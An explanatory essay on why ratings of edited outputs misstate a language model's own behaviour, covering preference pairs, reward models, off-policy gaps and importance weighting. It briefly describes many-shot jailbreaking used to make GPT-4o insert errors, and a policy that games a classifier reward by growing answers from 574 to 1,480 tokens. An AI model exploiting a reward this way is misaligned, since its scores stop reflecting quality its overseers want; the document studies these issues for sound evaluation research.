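# Rating Edited Outputs Instead of the Outputs a Language Model Actually Produces

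## What does it mean to rate an edited output?

Developers train and test language models on rated text. A person or another model reads a response and scores it or picks it over an alternative. In many datasets, a person or a stronger model first edits the response to correct a fact, change the tone or remove something dangerous. An *edited output* is a model's response that an *editor*, human or machine, changed before anyone rated it. The rating applies to the edited text, but it is easy to mistake it for a rating of the model.

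Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts. A team collects its answers to 1,000 prompts, about 100 of them harmful, and an editor repairs four in five of the harmful ones and changes nothing else. Raters then read the edited set and find 20 harmful answers, or 2%. That figure is correct for the edited set, but it understates the model's own rate, which is still 10% when nobody edits its answers.

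How much this matters depends on what the rating is for, and explaining that takes some vocabulary.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy may answer the same question differently each time, so a failure rate measures how often responses sampled from it fail.

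Many methods for shaping a policy start from *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the labels may come from people, a language model or an automatic check against a known answer.

A *reward model* turns such pairs into a scoring function. In the usual construction, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train that number to come out higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

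$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *r* is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the human label, so the penalty is large when the rejected response scores much higher than the preferred one. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change them, so a reward model's score is not a grade on an absolute scale.

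A *judge* does a similar job without this special training. It is a language model prompted in ordinary words to score or compare responses. Malik and colleagues tried both asking judges to pick the best of four responses and asking them to rate each response separately, and reported whichever method worked better.

Preferences can influence a policy's outputs in several ways. *Best-of-N* sampling draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward score, without changing the policy's weights. In *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps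 the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. As *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it, DPO replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This quantity compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy's starting point, and β sets the scale. Training widens the gap in this quantity between chosen and rejected responses. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed dataset and never samples from the policy, so the policy learns from whatever text the pairs contain, edited or not.

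### On-policy and off-policy text

*On-policy* text is sampled from the policy under study. Text written wholly or partly by anything else is *off-policy*, so an edited output is off-policy even if the editor changed only one sentence.

A response from model A is on-policy for A but off-policy for model B. A model's own earlier responses also become off-policy as training changes the model. Ackermann and colleagues point out that in the standard recipe, the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, which match the current policy only until the first update.

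*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) distinguishes on-policy from off-policy evaluation by what the evaluator supplies. In on-policy evaluation, the evaluator supplies a prompt and observes the response. In off-policy evaluation, the evaluator supplies fixed candidate responses, such as human rewrites, and records a preference or a score. The *off-policy gap* is the difference between a result measured on off-policy text and the same result measured on the model's own samples. In the invented example, the gap is eight percentage points.

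Off-policy text can still be good training material. When Sun and colleagues trained models with DPO, on-policy pairs produced about three times as much improvement as off-policy pairs for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as much for Zephyr. Their off-policy pairs came from an existing collection of responses, so the result concerns training on other models' text and provides little evidence about editing itself.

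### How editing differs from writing

Unlike a response that another model wrote from scratch, an edited response may contain a good part of the policy's own text. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, had people edit model responses by following written feedback, and noted that the edits kept most of the initial tokens.

An edit can change most of a response. In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) recommended that expert editors change between 20% and 40% of each response, but the experts changed 70% on average. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were given the same range in two of their three editing prompts, averaged 60% and 80%, respectively. The experts reported that rewriting a whole section often worked better than fixing parts of it, although the core content of the response remained. An "edited" output can therefore be anything from the original with a corrected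 date to something close to a new draft, so readers have to check how much was changed.

Even heavy rewording leaves traces of the original model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a response, and it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When they trained it on another model's paraphrases of the responses, its accuracy was still 91.4%. On one-paragraph summaries, accuracy fell to 58.1%, still well above chance. A response's content reflects the policy as well as its wording does, which is probably why an edited response is so easy to mistake for the policy's own.

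An editor also usually changes an output with an aim, whereas a second model writing from scratch may do better or worse than the policy, depending on its ability. Wang and colleagues wanted better answers. *VaPR* (2025), which deals with models that take images as well as text, uses editing to produce the rejected answers and keeps them close to the chosen ones in wording and length. An editor may also change only the style. In one of their prompts, Artemova and colleagues asked their model editors for more natural, native-sounding text. Changes made with an aim shift the average rating instead of partly cancelling out, as aimless changes would. In the invented example, every repair pushed the harm rate down.

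An editor who deliberately makes an output worse can insert a plausible mistake that the model would hardly ever make, and can fail to think of the mistakes the model often makes. Mistakes that an editor inserts or an instruction requests are *induced errors*, as opposed to *natural errors*, which the model makes without being asked to.

The length of the edited coding answers in the *HelpSteer3* data also reflects the editors' habits, as well as the models'. Editing made these answers 782 characters longer on average, while the average change in the other categories stayed under 100 characters. Wang and colleagues attribute the growth to added comments and explanations, and to code for edge cases that the original had missed.

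Language models also change the style of text they edit, though the best evidence comes from edits to human writing and may not carry over to edited model outputs. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared human texts with model-written and model-edited ones. Text that models wrote from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use of different words. Editing raised variety only slightly and lowered entropy, so models affected style differently when they edited than when they wrote from scratch. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after a language model had rewritten people's texts, classifiers more often judged the writers to be older and to have stronger moral concerns. If editing changes a model's text in similar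 ways, the result will match neither the policy's writing nor what the editor would have written alone.

Finally, editing projects often exclude some responses. Wang and colleagues excluded those that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and those rated not helpful, because they needed complete rewriting. Artemova and colleagues let editors skip responses for much the same reasons and discarded the skipped ones. This makes sense for studying editing, but it removes the policy's best and worst responses, so the failure rate among the remaining responses would be wrong even if raters judged the unedited originals.

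### Three questions for one dataset

A team with careful, honest ratings of edited responses may want to use them to learn which of two texts is better, how accurate a reward model or judge is, or how the policy behaves. Editing affects the answers to these questions very differently.

When a rating is meant to show which text is better, editing the texts can be harmless. If one answer gives the right dose of a medicine and the other gives the wrong dose, the first is better no matter who wrote or edited it. Editing can even help by making two answers differ in only one respect, so that it is clearer what the label is about.

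**How accurate is the reward model or judge?** Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it ranks the right response first. Malik and colleagues use one right response and three wrong ones for most of their benchmark, so guessing scores 25% there, compared with 50% on pairs. Accuracy depends on the set of comparisons, and edited ones can make it misleadingly high or low. Suppose the coding edits above were turned into pairs, with the edited answer as chosen and the original as rejected. A reward model that merely scored longer answers higher would probably get many of them right, whatever the quality of the code. Pairs with small, well-hidden edits may instead be harder than pairs of the policy's own samples. Accuracy on the policy's own samples is what matters in best-of-N and PPO, because there the reward model scores what the policy writes.

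A reward model can become less accurate even when no outputs are edited. Ackermann and colleagues describe this happening as training moves the policy away from the responses the reward model learned from. The scores keep rising while the quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. A model used as a judge may also show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate its own text above what its quality warrants. If the same model edited and judged an output, it would be scoring some of its own text.

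The 2% figure does not show how the policy behaves, because that is a question about frequencies. Razeghi argues that preference pairs cannot, in general, show how often a model asks for clarification instead of answering, how it trades one principle off against another, or what happens in a long conversation where it builds on its own earlier replies. The pairs contain no fresh samples from the model in which to count these behaviors. The argument is theoretical and covers all off-policy text, including edited responses.

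Rating edited text can rank models in the wrong order, as well as getting their rates of harmful answers wrong. Suppose a second invented model gives harmful answers to 6% of prompts, but these are subtler, so the editor catches only half of them. The edited sets now show harmful answers to 2% of prompts for the first model and 3% for the second, so the first model looks safer even though it is more dangerous.

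*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) treats the problem as statistical estimation. It uses a small number of human labels on one model's responses to evaluate a newer model, correcting for the difference between the two sets of text. The labelled text comes from another model rather than from edits, but the correction still requires unlabelled samples from the newer model as well as the old labels.

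The rating of the edited text is the right one to quote only when the editor is part of the product. For example, Wang and colleagues trained one model to draft a response, a second to comment on it, and a third to rewrite the draft using the comments. The whole system produces the rewritten response, so that response is on-policy for the system but still off-policy for the drafting model. Anyone who wanted to run the drafting model alone would have to measure it again.

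## How do edited responses get into preference and evaluation sets?

Dataset builders edit responses to improve them, damage them or change their style, and their aim usually determines how they use the edited text. An improved response becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, while a damaged one becomes the rejected response, with the unedited original as the chosen one. A restyled response can be either chosen or rejected, because changing the style should not affect which answer is right.

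### Edits that improve a response

Meta collected edits that improved responses for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models. For each prompt, annotators compared responses from two different models and marked on a four-level scale how much better the winner was. Meta then encouraged them to improve the winner, either by rewriting it themselves or by giving the model feedback and asking it to revise. Some prompts therefore had three ranked responses, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

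When a model revises its own response, its input includes the annotator's criticism. An ordinary user's prompt contains no such criticism, so the revision is not on-policy for that prompt, though it may look on-policy because the model wrote it.

Meta trained its reward model on these rankings, combining each prompt and all its responses, in shuffled order, into one training example. For DPO, it relied mainly on the newest batches, which came from its best recent models and so were closer to the outputs of the policy being trained.

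For the HelpSteer3 data, Wang and colleagues had different people criticise and edit the responses. Three to five annotators each wrote two to ten sentences of feedback on a response, beginning with a set phrase that rated it from "not" to "perfectly" helpful. The team kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most and sent them to a separate pool of annotators, who edited the response and summarised their changes. A language model then compared each summary with the feedback so that the team could discard comments the editor had apparently ignored. This process produced 14,461 edited responses. The team barred annotators from using language models, so the edits should be human work.

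Most of this data went into training a model to edit. Preference pairs came from a smaller set of 3,274 responses, each with a good edit as the chosen text. The rejected text was either the unchanged original or a bad edit, which followed the editor's own opinion instead of the feedback. Wang and colleagues included the originals because their first editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged. The labels therefore show whether someone acted on the feedback, and a "bad" edit may still have improved the response.

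For the project's main preference set, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared unedited responses from 17 models, yielding 40,476 pairs. Someone who says they trained a reward model "on HelpSteer3" could mean the edited or the unedited data, so it is worth checking which they used.

Edits that improve a response can also enter an evaluation without forming preference pairs. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. To test whether the critiques were useful, they used their reward model to select the best two answers from a small model. A reward model then critiqued these two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than the first, wrote a new answer guided only by the critiques. The team scored Gemini's answer.

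On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the small model scored 77.1% alone. After Gemini edited its answers, the score was 82.3% with critiques from a baseline reward model and 87.2% with critiques from the new one. Gemini was the editor in both cases, so the difference between those two scores is useful for comparing the critics. The gain over 77.1% is much weaker evidence about the small model, because Gemini wrote the final code and may have fixed bugs that no critique mentioned. Using the new reward model to choose the best of eight of the small model's unedited answers gave 86.0%.

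### Edits that add mistakes

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a widely used test of reward models, partly by inserting errors into good answers. For the chat section, they first had GPT-4o answer 519 prompts that called for factual knowledge. They then made it add factual errors to its answers through many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of unwanted behavior until the model continues the pattern. Human annotators checked that the original answer was accurate and that the altered version contained an error, and the team dropped the prompt if either check failed. In the paper's example, changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat wrong.

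The other sections did not use injected errors. For mathematics and code, the wrong answers are natural errors. Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, using known solutions and automatic tests to tell them apart. Prompts with injected errors make up about a tenth of the benchmark, or slightly more, since the paper gives the size of the chat section as 183 prompts in one place and 129 in another. But the overall score averages the four sections equally, so these prompts determine a quarter of it.

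The injected errors also changed the length of the chat answers. In their original formatting, the wrong answers averaged 489 tokens and the right ones 423. The mathematics pairs, which were sampled from the same model and not edited to match, were closer in length, with right and wrong answers both averaging 720 tokens.

Meta damaged responses too, when it trained Llama 3 to answer questions about images. It had text-only language models introduce subtle but meaningful errors into conversations from its training data, such as changing an object or adding a calculation mistake. Meta then used the original as the chosen response and the altered version as the rejected one. A text-only model can easily make an answer wrong without seeing the image, but it has little information about which objects the image model tends to confuse. Meta also used the image model's own discarded samples as rejected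 responses, to get more on-policy examples of bad answers.

Some builders control where the error goes. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) describes a test made from 100 prompts, in which GPT-4o wrote a false statement to fit the surrounding text and the builders inserted it at different points in answers of different lengths. Together with a second version that used harmful content, the test has 7,200 pairs. Such a set can test whether a reward model misses errors near the end of a long answer, which would be very hard to do with natural errors. The builders left out reasoning problems because an inserted error would break the logical flow. When a model makes a real error in a calculation, it usually carries the error into the later steps, but the steps after an inserted error still follow from the correct version.

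The method is older than most reward model benchmarks. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) describes using InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, to turn true sentences from documents into false ones. The prompt encouraged small edits by having the model write down the intended change, such as "his" to "her", before writing the false sentence.

### Edits that change the style

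GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting. Liu and colleagues wanted to find out whether reward models were responding to this style instead of the content, so they had GPT-4o remove the formatting from every answer, right or wrong, and then summarise the plain version. This gave them three versions of each answer, and they paired every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, for nine comparisons per prompt.

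A comparison is "easy" when the right answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, "normal" when their styles match, and "hard" when the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. A reward model that simply favours long, formatted text does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

Because of this design, RM-Bench contains much more edited text than the few injected errors alone. Eight of the nine comparisons contain at least one restyled answer. In the chat section, all nine contain edited text, because even the fully formatted wrong answer is an altered copy of the right one.

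Removing Markdown probably leaves the content nearly intact, but summarising must have removed most of the detail, since it cut the correct chat answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40. The human checks that Liu and colleagues describe come before the restyling, and a summary that short could in principle have left out the error that made an answer wrong.

RM-Bench is still in regular use. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained reward models on the unedited HelpSteer3 pairs and tested them on RM-Bench, so the training text came from other models and much of the test text was edited. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, also used RM-Bench during training. They estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. The pairs themselves stayed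 the same, but their weights depended partly on restyled text.

### Asking for a flawed answer instead

A dataset builder can also get a bad response by instructing a model to write one, without editing anything. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected both ordinary answers and answers written under instructions to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, Claude checked the sorting, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed.

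For another part of the benchmark, the team used a language model to rewrite the user's prompt slightly, had other models answer the new version, and used those answers as off-topic responses to the original prompt. Each answer may be a natural response to the prompt the model received. It is off-policy only because the benchmark pairs it with a different prompt.

Both methods produce induced errors. An editor can insert a mistake and keep everything else the same. A model writing from scratch may produce an answer with a different structure and length, but it can make the rest of the answer consistent with the mistake, as it often is in naturally wrong answers.

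### Why builders edit

One reason is that natural failures can be hard to find. When Malik and colleagues chose safety examples, the vast majority of recent models refused the right requests, so the team had to include deliberately less safe models and use special prompts to get bad responses from the others. On the factual questions, natural errors were the hardest test for reward models, but there were too few to use alone, so the team combined 213 natural completions with 269 written under instructions to make errors. This shortage is likely to get worse as models improve, at least for simple kinds of failure.

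Editing also makes responses easier to label correctly, because an editor who inserts a false claim knows what is wrong and where. Automatic tests can find wrong answers to programming problems but not to open-ended chat questions, which probably explains why Liu and colleagues inserted errors only in the chat section.

Another reason for taking the right and wrong answers from the same model is that earlier benchmarks often used a strong model for the better response and a weak one for the worse. A reward model could then score well by recognising the strong model's style, without detecting any error. Careful editing removes much of this difference in style. In *VaPR*, edited pairs stayed closely matched even for responses of more than 100 tokens, where pairs from other methods became less similar.

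The main reason to improve responses by editing them is that an editor can add text that the policy could not have produced. Best-of-N only chooses among the policy's own outputs, so if they all share a misconception, the winner will too. An expert editing the response can correct that misconception. Meta used edited responses in a late stage of its image training, with a small set of examples that people or its best models had rewritten and checked. Editing takes time, however, and Meta made it optional for the annotators who compared image answers because it had to balance the quality of the data against the quantity.

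### How much of a dataset is edited?

Most of the mixed collections described here do not report what share of their responses was edited. Meta said only that "a portion" of its Llama 3 text comparisons include an edited response. Readers have to work out the share for RM-Bench from its construction steps, and the result is uncertain because two sizes are given for the chat section. Sets made entirely by editing are easier to interpret because every pair contains an edit.

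Datasets could keep better records. *TOUMAII* (2026), a collection of 4.5 million preference pairs for models that call software tools, gives the exact number of pairs from each generating model. Although it is not an editing dataset, one could use the same kind of table to list editors.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed count of its preference data without separating out the edited answers. Seven experts spent about a year building Arabic and English data that reflects Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They looked at answers from three models, including the one the team planned to train, and kept only prompts on which at least one answer was unacceptable. They then wrote a new answer, edited a model's answer or adapted material from other sources. The team paired the preferred answers with the rejected model answers, giving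 5,386 pairs, and an expert had authored the preferred answer in 91.0% of them.

The 91.0% figure may include a good deal of edited model text, even though it sounds like a figure for human writing. Sencar and colleagues explain that in the project's related set of example answers, the "human-written" category can include model responses that an expert lightly edited, while the model category holds only answers copied word for word. If they counted the preference pairs the same way, the 91.0% includes an unknown number of edited answers. After the experts had finished, a language model corrected the answers' grammar, formatting and style, and another step used a language model to translate them between Arabic and English. Even an answer that an expert wrote from scratch could therefore reach the final dataset in a language model's wording.

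## Why might a rating of edited text not hold for the policy?

Editing changes which responses the raters see, so it can change any average of their ratings. To work out when it does, write *x* for a prompt, *y* for a response and *m(x, y)* for what a rater records, such as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy produces *y*, and let q(y|x) be the probability that the dataset's source, including any editor, produces it. The rating measures the average on the left, but a question about the policy needs the one on the right:

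$$\text{measured} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\,[m(x,y)] \qquad\qquad \text{wanted} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi}\,[m(x,y)]$$

The symbol E stands for an average over responses from the source written below it. Subtracting one from the other gives the off-policy gap for a prompt:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_y \big[q(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big]\,m(x,y)$$

The gap is zero if each response is as frequent in the dataset as in the policy's outputs. It is also zero if the responses that editing adds have the same average rating as the ones it removes. For example, an editor who changes British spelling to American may alter almost every response without affecting the share of harmful ones.

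For a reward model's accuracy, *m* is 1 when the model ranks a pair correctly, and the averages are taken over pairs. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs. In 800 of them one response is edited, and the reward model ranks 90% of these correctly. The other 200 are natural pairs, each made of two unedited samples from the policy, and it ranks 65% of these correctly. It gets 720 + 130 = 850 pairs right, so its reported accuracy is 85%. But in best-of-N or PPO it scores only the policy's own outputs, and its accuracy on those is 65%.

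A larger test set with the same mix would only make the 85% estimate more precise. The reported accuracy can even rise when the reward model gets worse at the job it was built for, which is judging natural outputs. For example, if a new version scored 95% on the edited pairs and 60% on the natural ones, its reported accuracy would be 88%.

There are at least three reasons why accuracy on edited and natural pairs might differ this much.

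### A good fit in the wrong place

A reward model only approximates people's preferences. Training makes the approximation good on the responses in the training data, but it can be poor on other responses, much as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve drifts away from the rest of the curve.

Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a formal result. Call the reward model's parameters θ, and let L_π(θ) be its average training loss on pairs of responses from the current policy. Let θ° be the best parameters for the responses in the dataset, and θ* the best ones for the current policy's responses. Then

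$$L_\pi(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\theta^*)$$

The inequality follows from the definition of θ*. More data of the same kind does not remove the difference, because it only brings the trained model closer to θ°. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The error carries over to PPO's updates, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and computing time.

The result concerns a policy that has moved away from its own earlier, unedited responses. It should apply to edited text too, because the argument does not depend on why the two sets of responses differ. The argument does assume that no setting of θ reproduces human preferences exactly.

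### Learning to recognise editing

If the edited response is the better one in every training pair, a reward model can reach perfect accuracy by detecting which response was edited, without learning anything about quality.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what the usual training method learns in a simple version of this situation. Suppose the chosen response always comes from one source, with probabilities p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, with probabilities p₋. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score becomes

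$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

up to a constant that does not affect comparisons. A response that the first source is ten times as likely to produce gets a score of about 2.3. If the two sources were equally likely beforehand, the logistic function of the score would be the probability that the response came from the first one. The score is therefore a guess about authorship, and it reflects quality only as far as the two sources differ in quality.

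The formula does not apply exactly to a response paired with its own edit, because the edit depends on the response. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), by the same three researchers, studies another kind of dependent pair, in which both responses come from one batch of samples and the better one always wins. Training on these pairs pushes the scores of winners and losers apart without limit unless something bounds them. Pairs in which the edit always wins have the same one-sided labels, so any feature that reliably separates edits from originals, such as the extra comments in the HelpSteer3 coding edits, would lower the training loss.

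Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, raised this worry about pairs in which a stronger model wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one. They argued that a reward model might rely on the stronger model's choice of verbs or its formatting. They therefore fine-tuned the policy on the stronger model's answers and paired samples from the fine-tuned policy, as the chosen responses, with samples from the original policy, as the rejected ones, so that both came from closely related models. In best-of-N tests, a reward model trained on these pairs did better than the ones trained with the stronger model's own text.

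Recognising where a text came from is a different skill from ranking the policy's outputs. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) found this with text from another model in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They trained a classifier to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. Given one answer from each, it scored the GPT-5.1 answer higher 83% of the time when the answers were written for adults and 91% when they were written for children. They then used the classifier to choose the best of 16 answers from the smaller model. A judge preferred its choice to a random alternative in 58.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. The 16 answers were often similar, which may explain part of the drop.

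In another experiment, the researchers used such a classifier as a fixed reward for training a policy. The classifier had learned to score longer answers higher, and the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the GPT-5.1 answers averaged 532. By the end, the classifier usually scored the policy's answers above GPT-5.1's. When the researchers kept retraining the classifier on the policy's latest answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

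The reward model can also learn the opposite shortcut. If an editor inserts an error into every rejected response, the model can learn to penalise signs of editing, such as a sentence that does not fit the text around it. Neither shortcut helps it score the policy's own samples, which contain no edits. How often reward models trained on edited pairs learn such shortcuts is an empirical question, which the next section discusses.

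The argument is weaker when both responses in a pair are edited, as in the HelpSteer3 pairs that contain a good edit and a bad one, because being edited no longer distinguishes the winner from the loser. A preference for edited-looking text may also help. For example, if editors mostly correct facts, then correct facts will be part of what makes a response look edited.

### Missing failures

A dataset may also leave out mistakes that the policy makes. Suppose 70% of a policy's bad answers contain wrong dates and the other 30% contain invented citations. An editor builds a test set by inserting only wrong dates, and a reward model catches 95% of them. Even if the reward model does equally well on the policy's own wrong dates, it could catch anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5% of all the policy's bad answers, depending on how it handles invented citations. Adding more wrong dates to the test set would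 not narrow that range.

The same omission is worse in training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, note that when data is limited, a reward model can give a high score to a response that people would dislike. Best-of-N and PPO optimize for high scores, so they are especially likely to find these responses. An error that affects one response in a thousand may hardly change the reward model's average accuracy, but it matters a great deal if the policy learns to produce that kind of response.

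Xu and colleagues responded by training the reward model to give lower scores to the responses that best-of-N would select, while still fitting the original preferences. On a Reddit post summarisation task, this raised the best-of-N win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The guarantee they prove still covers only policies whose responses the dataset represents well. Lowering these scores can limit the damage from a failure that is missing from the dataset, but it does not give the reward model examples of that failure to learn from.

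A dataset's usefulness depends on which comparisons it contains as well as on how good its best responses are. In their study of best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues found that choosing the winner from a larger batch makes the difference between winner and loser clearer, but leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. Expert edits probably have a similar effect. A reward model trained on poor drafts paired with excellent repairs gets few examples of choosing between two mediocre drafts, which it often has to do during best-of-N.

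### Importance weighting

Statisticians have a standard correction for data from the wrong source, called *importance weighting*. Each response gets a weight equal to its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the data source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[m(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,m(x,y)\right]$$

Suppose 80% of the responses in a dataset are short and 20% are long, while the policy writes 40% short and 60% long. Short responses get a weight of 0.5 and long ones a weight of 3. If 90% of the short responses and 50% of the long ones are correct, the unweighted accuracy is 82%. The weighted accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 × 90% plus 0.2 × 3 × 50%, or 66%, which is the policy's accuracy.

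The correction works only if the data source can produce every response the policy can, because a response that never appears in the data has no rating to weight. Even if it can, a few responses with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the method needs roughly e raised to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) samples, provided the logarithms of the weights do not vary too widely. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/q) over the policy's responses. In the example of short and long responses it is about 0.38, so the method needs few samples. But the divergence adds up over a response. At 0.2 per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 20, and the method would need about 485 million samples.

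*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the same threshold to rare events and derives an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size. Halving that bound takes sixteen times as many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, for a rare failure, the relevant divergence is between the data source and the policy's failing responses alone. Edited data is therefore poorly suited to estimating rare failures, because an editor who repairs failures makes those responses scarce.

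Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging the estimate by how much the weighted ratings vary within the sample. If the sample contains none of the rare, heavily weighted responses, the weighted ratings may vary little even though the estimate is wrong.

### Retraining the reward model with weights

Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. They multiply each pair's training loss by

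$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where y_w and y_l are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the current policy and π₁ is the starting policy that wrote them. As the dataset grows, the retrained reward model approaches θ*, the best fit for the current policy, without any new labels. The bound on its error is proportional to the largest weight, so the guarantee becomes weak when the weights are large.

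In principle, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, which would take far too much computing. Ackermann and colleagues instead train the policy on 100,000 samples, compute new weights, retrain the reward model on the same labelled pairs, and repeat. Each round, they also change the reference policy in PPO's penalty from the starting policy to the latest one.

The first test used a toy problem in which each "response" is a point on a plane. With ordinary PPO, the small reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. With weighted retraining, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

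In the language model experiments, a large reward model replaced human raters. It labelled the training pairs and later judged the trained policy's responses against reference responses. On Reddit summaries, a policy built on Pythia 1B, a small open model, won 62.9% of comparisons after PPO and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method, averaged over three runs. In all six combinations of model and task tested, the better of the two-round and three-round versions beat the baseline, which was PPO or a close relative, by between 3 and 28 percentage points. Most of these results come from a single run. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and the final judgments instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

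Importance weighting accounts for only part of these gains. In one set of single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the penalty's anchor, without retraining the reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. About two thirds of the improvement after three rounds therefore came from moving the anchor.

The language model experiments also used very weak weighting. Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001 to stop a few pairs from dominating, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. Training with powers of up to 0.03 still beat PPO, with win rates of 70.0% to 74.3% compared with PPO's 64.4%. The toy problem used the full weights, but the language model results give little evidence of how well a full correction would work on real text.

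### Why weighting breaks down for edits

All the responses in those experiments came from a known policy, so the researchers could calculate both probabilities. An editor makes this much harder.

Suppose an editor changes five words in a response. The policy would have given each new word a probability of 0.0001, while the editor gave each a probability of 0.5. If every other word is equally likely under both, the weight is

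$$\left(\frac{0.0001}{0.5}\right)^5 = 0.0002^5 \approx 3\times10^{-19}$$

or about 3 in 10 to the 19th power. A million such responses together would count for less than a trillionth of one response with a weight of 1, so weighting in effect throws the edited text away. The assumption about the other words is generous, too. An editor copies the unchanged words almost with certainty, whereas the policy might have written many of them differently, and this makes the true weight smaller still.

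Flattening the weights does not solve the problem. Raising the weight in this example to the power 0.001 makes it about 0.96, so the edited response counts almost as much as it would without a correction for the editing. With weights this flat, the method no longer ignores the edits as it does with full weights, but it ignores the difference between the editor and the policy.

The editor's probabilities are usually unknown. People cannot report the probability of each word they choose. A model editor provides these probabilities, but only for a given original. Finding how likely the whole process was to produce an edited response would require adding up the probabilities over every original that could have led to it. Ackermann and colleagues name the need to know the data source's probabilities as a limitation of their method.

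Responses that editing removes cause the opposite problem. In the invented example from the first section, the policy is harmful 10% of the time and the edited dataset 2%, so the remaining harmful answers would need an average weight of 5 to restore the true rate. If the editor had repaired every harmful answer, no weight could restore it. A dataset written by a language model always meets the method's formal requirement, because language models give every possible response at least a tiny probability, but a dataset whose editor reliably fixes a certain mistake does not meet it.

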